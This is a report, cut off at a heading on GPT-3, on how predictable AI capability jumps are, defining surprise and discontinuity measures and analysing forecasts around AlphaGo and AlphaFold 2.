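# What the record of AI capability surprises says about the predictability of extreme outcomes

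## Surprise, trend and discontinuity: what the words mean and how each is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. People have tried to predict its progress for about as long as it has existed. Researchers answer surveys about when machines will manage a given task, forecasting groups assign probabilities to milestones, and companies announce target dates. In the past decade, AI systems have reached several famous milestones, including some in Go and competition mathematics, much earlier than most forecasters expected. Some other advances, such as driverless cars, came later than their makers promised.

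When AI does something earlier than expected, either the technology jumped or the forecasts misread a steady trend. People often treat these as the same thing, but the difference matters for judging whether extreme outcomes from AI, good or catastrophic, would come with any warning. If the technology departs sharply from its past trend, even a careful observer of that trend has little to go on. If the trend was steady and forecasters misread it, the information they needed was available.

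In this report, a *surprise* is an outcome to which earlier forecasts gave low probability. A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured quantity well beyond that quantity's earlier trend. Because the first depends on what forecasters expected and the second on how the technology progressed, either can occur without the other.

Suppose the best program's score on a yearly translation test has risen by five points every year for six years, from 20 to 50. A panel of experts decides that the easy gains are over and gives a one-in-sixteen chance that next year's result will reach 55. The score then reaches 55, which surprises the panel even though it continues the trend exactly.

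Suppose an island's ferry crossing takes 40 minutes and has been getting half a minute shorter each year. Then a bridge opens, and drivers cross in five minutes. In one day, the crossing time has improved by as much as it would have in about 70 years of ferry progress. Nobody is surprised, because the local paper printed the opening date long before, and anyone on the island would have given the bridge a 95% chance of opening on time.

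### Measuring surprise

If a forecaster gave an outcome probability *p* and it happened, the surprise is −log₂(*p*) bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. A coin landing heads carries one bit, the translation score carried four for the panel that gave it one chance in sixteen, and the bridge carried about 0.07. An event given one chance in a hundred carries 6.6 bits. An event given a probability of zero carries infinitely many, which is a good reason never to forecast zero. The bits of independent events add up. Two independent outcomes at one in eight carry three bits each and six together, because the chance of both is one in sixty-four.

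An observer can learn little about a forecaster from one surprise. Forecasters show good *calibration* when their stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so if they give each of twenty events a 10% chance, about two should happen. Measuring surprise in bits gives a way to check this. For a calibrated forecaster who always gives 10%, the average surprise per forecast, including forecasts of events that don't happen, is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. If eight of the twenty events happen, the average is about 1.4 bits, three times what it should be, and the forecaster has been too sure of slow progress. The check needs the full list of forecasts, because a list of famous AI surprises leaves out the 10% events that didn't happen.

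Most forecasts about AI concern a date or a score, and a careful forecaster gives these as a *forecast distribution*, which spreads the probability over all the possible values. For the best score on some test a year from now, she might give a median of 45 and a 10% chance of a result above 60. If the result is 70, the relevant *p* is the probability she gave to a score of 70 or higher. That is less than 0.1, so the surprise is more than 3.3 bits. (The probability of exactly 70 isn't used because it depends on how finely the scale is divided.) Many published forecasts give only a median, which isn't enough to calculate the surprise. A forecaster whose median date for some milestone was 2040 may have given it a 20% chance or a 1% chance of arriving by 2030. If it arrives in 2030, the surprise is 2.3 bits in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

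### Measuring a discontinuity

Here the unit is years of earlier progress, a measure that comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, part of a study of past technologies. For a quantity that has grown in a straight line,

size = (observed value − predicted value) ÷ yearly rate.

Suppose a score has risen by 2 points a year and that trend puts it at 50 this year. If the actual result is 60, the discontinuity is 5 years, because the 10-point gap equals 5 years of progress at the earlier rate.

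For a quantity that has grown exponentially, with a constant doubling time, one counts extra doublings:

size = log₂(observed value ÷ predicted value) × doubling time.

If the quantity doubles every 2 years and the new value is 8 times the trend value, it is three doublings ahead of the trend, so the discontinuity is 6 years.

Both formulas compare the new value with the value expected by that date, so the previous record affects the result only through the trend. If a century passes without improvement and then all the progress expected over that century arrives at once, the measured size of the jump is zero. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities, and calls those of at least a hundred years large.

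Measuring discontinuities in years makes it possible to compare bridges with test scores, but the result depends on the trend line chosen. For example, three measurements taken two years apart might be 10, 20 and 40, followed two years later by 100. A straight line from the first point to the third rises by 7.5 a year and predicts 55, which gives a discontinuity of 6 years. An exponential trend that doubles every two years predicts 80, which gives about eight months. A real example is the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the AI Impacts study led by Katja Grace, estimates that the ship was around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in warship sizes, but 11 to 13 years ahead if the same warships are fitted with a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward the vertical.

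When data are noisy or sparse, a new point may land far from the best-guess line without being very surprising, because anyone who had looked at the scatter should have spread their probability widely. A jump may therefore equal many years of progress at the previous rate but be only slightly surprising when measured in bits. For this reason, AI Impacts has a researcher judge whether each jump departs from a clear trend, and reserves the word "robust" for those that do.

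AI progress has its own version of this problem because it is so often measured with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. Plotting the best score so far against the date gives a trend. But a percentage score cannot exceed 100, so a rising straight line cannot continue indefinitely, and a new benchmark has only a few data points. The choice of curve matters a great deal when scores are near zero. A rise from 1% to 8% is three doublings on an exponential trend but seven percentage points on a linear one, and a rise from zero cannot be measured in doublings.

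### Bends in the line and jumps in spending

A forecast can also miss because of a *change of growth rate*, a shift to a new slope without any single large jump. If the score that rose by 2 points a year starts to rise by 4, it stands 2 points above the old line after one year and 10 points above after five. Those 10 points equal 5 years of progress at the old rate, the same figure as in the worked example. Someone who sees only the endpoints, and not the points in between, cannot tell this steady but faster progress from a leap. AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point of a faster run, so it takes two odd results in a row to reset the expected rate. The printing press is a related case. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the doubling time of book production in Western Europe falls from 104 years to 43 shortly after the press was invented.

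A forecaster who keeps the old slope after a single jump is right again once they start from the new level, but one who keeps it after a bend falls further behind each year and may be surprised several times by the same change in slope.

The remaining explanation is an *input jump*, a sudden rise in the computing power, money or staff devoted to a problem, which can raise results without any new method. Suppose the score gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and computing power has been growing tenfold every two and a half years, which gives the familiar trend of 2 points a year. Then one laboratory buys a hundred times as much computing power as the trend predicted, and its system scores 10 points above the line, 5 years early. The result is a discontinuity when plotted against the date, but it falls on the old line when plotted against computing power. The people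 who approved the budget could have predicted the score exactly, but outsiders could have done so only if the budget was public. The laboratory cannot easily repeat the jump, because another hundredfold increase would cost a hundred times as much again.

Real cases mix these. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first nuclear weapons, cost around $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, as Grace notes. But the weapons also got their energy from nuclear fission, which no earlier explosive had used, so money can be only part of the explanation.

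*Trend extrapolation* forecasts by continuing the past trend line, straight or exponential. It does well as long as the slope and the inputs behave as before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a quantitative model of when advanced AI will arrive, says its best guess is that the method has a better historical record than intuition alone. It also acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. That best guess comes from people who use the method, and testing it would require the kind of case-by-case comparison that the measures above allow.

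### Black swans and dragon kings

So far the jumps have been modest. Two writers have proposed rival names for extreme events and give opposite advice about predicting them.

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb defines a *black swan* as an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. After it has happened, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb adds in a footnote that a highly expected event that fails to happen is also a black swan.

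He insists that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Black swans come from the limits of what people know, so a black swan "is not an objective phenomenon". The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the perpetrators. In the terms used above, a black swan is a very large surprise with very large consequences, whether or not any trend broke. Often the surprise can't be measured in bits, because the outcome wasn't on the forecaster's list.

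Taleb concludes that people should stop trying to predict such events and instead make themselves robust to the bad ones and open to the good ones. He imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 11. The law prevents the attack without anyone having forecast it, but nobody can see that it worked, and the public resents the expense. Taleb also argues that if the authorities had thought the attack plausible the day before, they would have taken precautions and it would not have happened. More generally, where there is an adversary or a chance to prepare, believing a forecast can make it wrong.

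The second name comes from the physicist Didier Sornette, who has long studied earthquakes and financial crashes. He starts from the *heavy tail*, a distribution in which very large events are far more likely than under a bell curve. The standard form is the power law, where the chance of an event larger than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^μ. For earthquakes μ is about 2/3, so a quake that releases ten times the energy is only four or five times rarer. When small and great events follow the same power law, researchers usually infer that one mechanism produces them all. On this view, a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop, and nothing distinguishes it in advance. Sornette takes this to be the black-swan view, though Taleb's argument in his prologue is based on human ignorance and does not require a particular distribution.

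Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, contrasts this with the *dragon king*, an extreme event that is "statistically and mechanistically different" from smaller events. "King" refers to monarchs whose wealth lies far beyond the curve that fits their subjects' wealth, and "dragon" to a different kind of animal. His plainest example is Paris. The sizes of French cities follow a power law quite well, except that Paris is several times larger than the curve predicts. He attributes this to centuries of centralised government, which fed the capital's growth.

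A stock-market crash shows how assuming that events are independent can make an extreme outcome look far less likely than it is. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in one day about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If such falls were independent, three in a row would have a chance of one in a billion, or about once in four million years. Yet markets have fallen by that much and more several times in living memory, because in a crash each loss helps to bring on the next. The crash carries 30 bits of surprise if the falls are assumed to be independent, but far fewer for somebody who knew that one loss makes another more likely.

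Sornette argues that a dragon king may be preceded by warning signs because it has a mechanism of its own. Many of his examples occur when a system nears a tipping point, and *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) lists the signs that theory predicts there: the system recovers more slowly from small shocks, its fluctuations grow, and its parts begin to move together. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, concedes that such signs show that a change of regime is near but not when it will happen. Some dragon kings may have no warning signs, in which case one can only estimate how often they occur.

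Sornette and Ouillon also argue that the black-swan view encourages irresponsibility, since nobody can be held responsible for a pure surprise. That seems unfair to Taleb, whose legislator acts without waiting for a forecast. Sornette and Ouillon acknowledge that their own idea is vulnerable to chance. A power law sometimes produces, by luck alone, a largest event at least ten times the size of the second largest, and a researcher looking for dragon kings will find that event and propose a mechanism for it.

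## AlphaGo and the forecasts for computer Go

Go is a Chinese board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. For decades computers played it badly. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches, largely by counting pieces. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why this method fails in Go. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves at each turn, against roughly 40 in chess, and a game lasts about 350 moves instead of 50. A stone's value also depends on the whole board, so nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position.

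Forecasters expected computers to take a long time to beat humans at Go. In 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the New York Times suggested that it might take a hundred years or more (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). Progress sped up from about 2005, when programmers began to use *Monte Carlo tree search*. To judge a position, the program plays out the rest of the game many times with random moves and counts how often it wins, rather than using a scoring formula. It then looks more deeply at the moves that did best.

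By 2014 one such program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional who gave it a four-stone head start. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had built a rival program, rated this as very strong amateur play and noted that progress had slowed over the past few years. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" but gave no date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, estimated in Wired that year that it would take a decade or more.

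Other people expected superhuman Go sooner. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay that the policy researcher Miles Brundage published in March 2016, lists several of them. In 2015 Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long it would take, and Bowling said five years at most. At a gathering at about the same time, specialists in game AI had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and found that programs would pass the best humans around 2015.

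None of these people published a probability, so the surprise cannot be calculated in bits. Brundage also knew of no systematic survey of expert opinion on computer Go. The claim that AlphaGo astonished the experts therefore depends on a few well-known remarks, and collecting Bowling's and Yamashita's remarks instead would have led to a different conclusion.

### What AlphaGo did

AlphaGo came from DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Its designers kept the tree search and added two *neural networks*, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples. The *policy network* proposes promising moves. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. Earlier Go programmers had given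 up on writing such a scoring method by hand.

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships. It won all five formal games, though Fan won two of the five faster informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

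*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, states that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. It cites three works for this belief, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. If the two older works did predict that it would take at least ten years, they were right.

Researchers compare Go programs on the *Elo scale*, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player 200 points ahead should score about 75%, as *truth from zero* (2017) explains. DeepMind's tournament rated Crazy Stone, the best of the earlier programs, at 1929 and Fan Hui at 2908. AlphaGo was rated 2890 on a single machine and 3140 on a large network of machines. Crazy Stone was 1,211 points behind the networked version and should win about one game in a thousand against it.

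### Brundage's argument about hardware

Brundage thought the achievement impressive but less sudden than the news coverage suggested. He first looked at how strong other Go programs already were. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records that programmers started adding neural networks to Go programs late in 2014. By early 2016 a Facebook program built by one or two researchers was two or three amateur grades stronger than it had been a few months before. (Amateur grades count down to 1 *kyu*, then up from 1 *dan*.) An experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached 7 dan on an online Go server, one grade above the Zen in DeepMind's tournament. DeepMind's chart left out both newer programs, so the gap it showed was somewhat too wide.

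Brundage then compared the hardware. Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors. AlphaGo's biggest version used 1,920 of them and 280 graphics processors, chips that run neural networks quickly, and he knew of no earlier Go program that had come near that. Silver reports that when DeepMind varied only the hardware, AlphaGo rated 2181 with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and 3168 in its biggest version. The added hardware alone took it from amateur to professional strength. On the smaller setup, it was not far above Crazy Stone.

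Brundage concluded from this that people were comparing two different kinds of record. *Modeling progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) had already discussed how to separate faster hardware from better algorithms. In the case of Go, he argued that AI has several states of the art at once, including the best performance by a small team with modest computing power and the best by a large team with massive computing power. Crazy Stone held the record in something like the modest category, and AlphaGo set one in the massive category, where nobody had seriously competed. He added that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, some of them experts in computer Go, and a large collection of human games to train on. Much of AlphaGo's lead came from an input jump, as defined earlier.

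The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage tested his view by extrapolating the relation between graphics processors and Elo to the thinking time the match would allow. This gave AlphaGo a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee's level. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won. But DeepMind had also improved the program since October, so the win doesn't show that his extrapolation from hardware was right.

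### How many years ahead?

Brundage estimated that AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, but it wasn't obvious to him that AlphaGo was ahead at all after allowing for hardware, data and effort. The published ratings allow a rough calculation.

The leading program played at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997, according to computer-go.info. In March 2013, Crazy Stone beat the nine-dan professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone head start, which puts it between 5 and 6 dan under the site's conversion rules. Programs therefore gained about ten grades in fifteen years. A grade was worth about 150 Elo points in DeepMind's tournament, where the programs at 5 kyu, 2 dan and 6 dan rated 431, 1298 and 1929, so the trend is about 100 points a year. The table converts AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone into years of progress at that rate. It also uses double the rate, because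 progress was much faster in the first years of tree search.

| AlphaGo version | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years ahead at 100 points a year | Years ahead at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, 1 graphics processor | 2181 | 252 | 2.5 | 1 |
| One machine, 2 graphics processors | 2738 | 809 | 8 | 4 |
| One machine, 8 graphics processors | 2890 | 961 | 10 | 5 |
| Many machines, 176 graphics processors | 3140 | 1,211 | 12 | 6 |

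Without adjusting for hardware, AlphaGo was about twelve years ahead of the long trend and six years ahead of the faster one. With the hardware matched as closely as the ratings permit, the lead shrinks to between one and two and a half years. Including the experimental Zen, at one grade higher, would remove most of that lead.

These figures are fragile. The biggest difficulty is in the first two rows of the table: a second graphics processor added 557 points, more than five years of progress at the slower rate. Presumably the search was waiting on a single overloaded chip. A comparison on "equal hardware" thus gives two and a half years or eight depending on one component, which Crazy Stone had no use for anyway. (DeepMind also gave AlphaGo two seconds a move in the games behind those two rows, while Crazy Stone had five, which makes AlphaGo look slightly weaker than it was.)

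Another way to allow for hardware is to estimate how strong Crazy Stone would have been on 1,202 ordinary processors, the number behind the bottom row and about five doublings of what it had. AlphaGo gained only about 55 points per doubling when DeepMind went from 8 graphics processors to 280. Facebook's *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reported that a later Go program still gained about 200 points from each doubling of its search. At the slower rate of progress, AlphaGo's lead is nine years if Crazy Stone gains 55 points per doubling, and less than two years if it gains 200. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster of AlphaGo's size, which would have settled much of this question.

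The choice of trend matters at least as much. Progress in Go programs had recently slowed, so Crazy Stone was probably a year or two behind the long-term trend by 2015, and every figure in the table should come down by about that much. Yamashita extended a trend line in 2011 and expected superhuman play around 2015. It arrived a year or two after that, so AlphaGo wasn't early by his forecast.

### The objection that the line hides a new method

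In 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how abruptly advanced AI would arrive, and an argument about the language model GPT-3 in the surrounding discussion returned to AlphaGo. One commenter objected to treating AlphaGo as the next point on a line through the older programs. He argued that tree search had stalled by then, and that even in 2021 programs using tree search alone were far weaker than human champions. On this view, progress is a series of S-shaped curves in which each method improves quickly and then levels off, and overall progress continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. Saying that the trend continued therefore describes the progress but doesn't explain it.

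DeepMind's experiments support his account of the cause. Silver reports ratings for versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, playing at five seconds a move on one machine. With both networks, it rated 2890. With neither, it relied on tree search and random games and rated 1457, well below Crazy Stone, whose random games used more hand-written knowledge of Go. The extra graphics processors helped only because AlphaGo had networks to run on them. The effects of hardware and method can't be cleanly separated here, and Brundage's subtraction credits hardware with some of the networks' contribution.

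Brundage also overstated one result in the other direction. He wrote that AlphaGo beat all earlier programs even without tree search, but the policy network on its own had a rating of only 1517. The version that beat those programs without random games still used tree search and scored positions with the value network.

The objection is weaker as an argument that nobody could have seen AlphaGo coming. Neural networks had been publicly improving Go programs for about a year before the Fan Hui match, so anyone following that work had reason to shorten a forecast made in 2014. Yamashita's forecast is harder to interpret. It came within a year or two of the right date, although he could hardly have known in 2011 which method would succeed. His extrapolation was in effect a bet that someone would find one. By 2014 the slowdown was a reason to doubt that bet, and Coulom, who knew tree search as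 well as anyone, may have been giving a sensible forecast for tree search. A forecaster who took seriously both a continued slowdown and the discovery of a new method would have spread the probability widely, with a good share on the next five years. Yamashita's success in Go is only weak evidence of how often such bets succeed. The commenter himself acknowledged that Go is an easy case for trend lines, because Elo measures winning, which is the whole aim of the game.

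### Crossing the human range

Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner-level to superhuman play, though AlphaGo's last steps were quick. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968, beginner-level play to some time before 1987, and superhuman play to 2017. That year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and DeepMind followed with a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one he had faced.

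Programs spent most of that time in the amateur grades. They were still at strong amateur level in 2014 and had passed the best professionals by 2017. Brundage had noticed that more hardware alone could raise AlphaGo much of the way from one level to the other, and he took this as a hint that human players span a fairly narrow part of the possible range of skill. He also thought that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, with the same algorithms and faster computers, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step.

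## AlphaFold in the protein-structure contests of 2018 and 2020

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can find the shape, for example by passing X-rays through crystals of the protein, but the work is slow and expensive. For about fifty years researchers have tried to compute the shape from the order of the amino acids instead.

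Since 1994, researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods every two years at a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain how it works in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2020 round. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not yet made public. They send the sequences to the competing groups, which usually have three weeks to return their models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. Because the competitors cannot see the answers, they cannot tune their programs to fit them, which is a common worry with benchmarks.

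The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of four percentages. Assessors lay the model over the real structure and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom). A model with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its amino acids inside those limits scores 70. As a rough guide, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who had competed himself, writes in his essay *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that random models score about 20, a model with the right general shape about 50, and one with the small details right more than 90.

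The assessors also sort the proteins by difficulty. If experimenters have already solved a related protein, a group can use that structure as a template. Proteins in the hardest class, *free modelling*, have no solved relative to serve as one.

### Scores before and after DeepMind entered

CASP scores barely moved for most of the contest's history. The best group's median score over all proteins was 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, and then stagnated, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. On the hardest proteins, the best score was still only around 40 in 2016, according to AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020). The runner-up figures below come from a weaker source, a press report that the forum user erek reposted in *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins*. The 58 for 2018 also comes from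 that report, where it is described as an average. AIhub gives "under 60".

| Year | Best group, all proteins | Best group, hardest proteins | Next group, hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | – | – |
| 2002 | about 60 | – | – |
| 2016 | about 60 | about 40 | – |
| 2018 | at least 66 | 58 | about 52 |
| 2020 | 92.4 | 87 | about 61 |

The long stagnation ended before DeepMind entered the contest. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. By comparing the sequences of many related proteins, researchers can look for pairs that change together and infer which parts of the chain lie close to each other. Around 2014 this began to work well enough to help with the hardest proteins, and by 2016 several groups were using neural networks to improve the inferences. Accuracy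 also improved on easier proteins, those with templates. According to CASP's website, it rose twice as much from 2014 to 2018 as from 2004 to 2014, or five times as fast per year.

### AlQuraishi's forecast in 2018

DeepMind entered for the first time at CASP13, in 2018, with a program called AlphaFold. Its neural network estimated the probability of each possible distance between every pair of amino acids. The program turned these estimates into a score that was lower for likelier shapes, then adjusted a trial shape step by step to lower its score until it settled. Other researchers were close behind. Jinbo Xu had published a similar method of predicting distances a few weeks before the results came out, and some competitors expected him to win.

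AlphaFold won CASP13, the 2018 contest. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) compared its progress with the average gain per contest on the hardest proteins between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold gained about 1.8 times that average, or "roughly two CASPs in one". The next best group, led by Yang Zhang, gained almost exactly the average.

He told readers to take these units with "a mountainful of salt", because they came from just a few contests and the difficulty of the proteins varies from round to round. (*Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13*, which covers the easier class that year, makes a similar complaint.) He also pointed out that the gain from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large in points as AlphaFold's, though it made few headlines. His average therefore combined one contest with very little progress and one with a great deal, and AlphaFold's "two contests" roughly matched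 the pace of the contest before. Finally, he warned that DeepMind's effect might not recur, because a company with such strong engineers could join the field for the first time only once.

AlQuraishi then forecast that if the steeper trend continued, the average score on the hardest proteins would reach about 85 in two more contests, by 2022, and researchers could call the problem of predicting a protein's general shape solved. But he saw no real reason to believe that the trend would continue without new ideas. He later published an updated version of the essay as a peer-reviewed letter in *Bioinformatics*, and *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* cites his judgement that AlphaFold was an anomalous leap.

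### The 2020 result

At CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all proteins. The organisers regard a score above 90 as competitive with experiment, because experimental structures contain errors too. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, DeepMind's account of its entry, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that 63% of domains (58 of 92) scored above 90, where a domain is a part of a protein that the assessors score separately. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who count slightly differently, give about two-thirds.

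The assessors rank groups by adding up how many standard deviations each one stands above the average on each protein. In 2020 DeepMind's total was 244.0, and the runner-up, David Baker's group, had 90.8. In 2018 AlphaFold had scored 52.8 on the hardest proteins and the next group 36.6, a much smaller lead in proportion. HackerNoon's *AI can now predict protein shapes with near perfect accuracy*, a reprint of DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, gives the typical error in the position of the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next best method.

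The runner-up's method and Zhang's both used many of the ideas in the 2018 AlphaFold, according to Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that by 2020 other groups had passed AlphaFold's 2018 performance, and that their fully automatic programs roughly matched it. On the hardest proteins, the second-best score rose from about 52 to about 61, close to the gain that AlQuraishi's estimate implies for an ordinary contest, while the best score rose by 29.

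DeepMind had replaced its program rather than enlarged it, and Jumper and colleagues call the two systems "entirely different". In the first AlphaFold, a network predicted distances and a separate search looked for a shape that fit them. AlphaFold 2 uses one network, which reads the related sequences directly and passes information back and forth between them and its current estimate of which amino acids are near each other. It then outputs the positions of the atoms and feeds the result through the network again to refine it. Because the whole process is one network, DeepMind could train every part of it to get the final shape right.

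AlQuraishi was astonished. When he heard DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80. People on Twitter quoted his 2018 essay as a correct prediction, and he replied that it was not one. He had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, though he acknowledged he had never written this down. His written forecast of about 85 on the hardest proteins by 2022 came true one contest early.

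Other evidence that the field expected slower progress is also retrospective. In DeepMind's (2020) announcement, the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Better evidence comes from a decision the organisers made in 2008, when they added a contest for refining models on the assumption that methods based on data would never reach atomic accuracy without some simulation of the physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues now say that the assumption seems to have been wrong.

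### The size of the jump

Among the well-known AI surprises, AlphaFold 2 is the strongest candidate for a true discontinuity. One group with a new method pulled far ahead in a blind test, while the rest of the field improved at about its usual rate. How many years of progress this represents depends on the earlier trend, so the table below applies the straight-line formula to four possible trends.

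| Earlier trend | Points a year | Expected in 2020 | Actual in 2020 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest proteins, 2016–2018 gain continues | 9 | 76 | 87 | 1.2 |
| Hardest proteins, ordinary gains after AlphaFold's 2018 score | 5 | 68 | 87 | 3.8 |
| Hardest proteins, ordinary gains after the 2016 score | 5 | 60 | 87 | 5.4 |
| All proteins, average gain 1994–2016 | 0.6 | 62 | 92.4 | about 50 |

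The "ordinary" rate in the middle rows comes from AlQuraishi's estimate that the 2018 contest brought 1.8 contests' worth of progress. The best score rose by 18 points that year, so an ordinary contest would bring 10 points, or 5 a year. This rate is approximate because he used averages and most of these scores are medians. If the true rate was half as high, the second row would become 9.6 years.

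The last row gives a huge jump because it assumes that twenty years of near-stagnation were the normal state of the field. By 2018 that was no longer reasonable. AI Impacts generally needs three points to start a new trend, and the contests of 2014, 2016 and 2018 provide them. The first row follows this rule and puts AlphaFold 2 only about a year ahead. As a cross-check, CASP's website gives the average of the best models from any group on the hardest proteins, which was 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018. Continuing that line gives 78.5 for 2020. The organisers' trend line for 2020 ends at about 85 for difficult proteins, which is again about a year ahead.

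On these figures, the faster growth that began around 2014 accounts for much of the apparent leap, and AlphaFold 2 added a jump equal to between one and five years of progress, or perhaps nearly ten. AlQuraishi's warning matters for choosing between the rows. If DeepMind's arrival was a one-off, forecasters should have expected progress to return to the ordinary rate after 2018, as in the second row. That expectation was sensible but badly wrong, because DeepMind's second gain was larger than its first.

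### Does the jump survive scrutiny?

The organisers checked the difficulty of the 2020 proteins and found them harder than those of the previous few contests, so an easy set does not explain AlphaFold's result that year.

Money and staff are a more serious possibility, since AlphaGo's lead had come largely from hardware. DeepMind's team was larger than a typical academic group and had unrivalled expertise in neural networks. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a group could have obtained as much computing power. They add that the other competitors together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, but split them among many rival groups. If so, inputs to the field as a whole did not jump sharply, though its strongest competitor was much better staffed than its rivals.

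Nobody has published a comparison of the old and new programs on matched hardware, as was done for AlphaGo, so we cannot subtract the effect of resources. AlQuraishi guessed in 2018 that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas and half from engineering. He also thought that the team would probably have missed the ideas if it had not been able to test so many so quickly, which makes the division hard to defend even as a guess. The supply of data explains little, because experimenters were not publishing new structures at an increasing rate.

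The Baker group reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's within a year. This suggests that an academic laboratory had the resources to develop the method once it knew roughly what to do. It doesn't show that such a laboratory would have found the method by itself in 2021, because DeepMind had by then described the main ideas at the CASP conference.

The scale's upper limit of 100 distorts the measurement in the other direction. At 9 points a year, ten years of progress would be 90 points, so a program expected to score 76 would have to score 166 to be ten years ahead. At 5 points a year, the expected score would be 68 and the program would still need 118. No result in 2020 could have met AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on the hardest proteins unless the earlier trend was much slower. The practical ceiling is nearer 90 than 100, and the last points are harder to gain because they depend on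 fine detail. Error measured in ångströms has no such ceiling, and the next best method's error was almost three times AlphaFold's, but a comparison within one contest gives no earlier trend from which to count years.

AlphaFold 2 was also useful to experimenters outside the contest's scoring. Henning Tidow's group had spent about two years trying to work out the structure of one membrane protein from its crystal data. Starting from AlphaFold 2's model, the group finished in hours, according to the Oxford post.

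AlphaFold 2 solved a narrower problem than the phrase "protein folding" suggests. It predicts one stable shape for a single chain, usually with the help of related sequences. Many proteins work in groups of several chains, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues report little progress on those in 2020. Of the five AlphaFold 2 predictions that scored below 70, three were for chains in such groups, where neighbouring chains affect their shape. AlQuraishi thought that most of the remaining problems were now matters of engineering, except for explaining how a chain folds, which he thought might take five years or a hundred. Predictions for groups of chains improved quickly, and at the 2022 contest the score for how well models reproduce the contacts between chains almost doubled.

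## GPT-3 and abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

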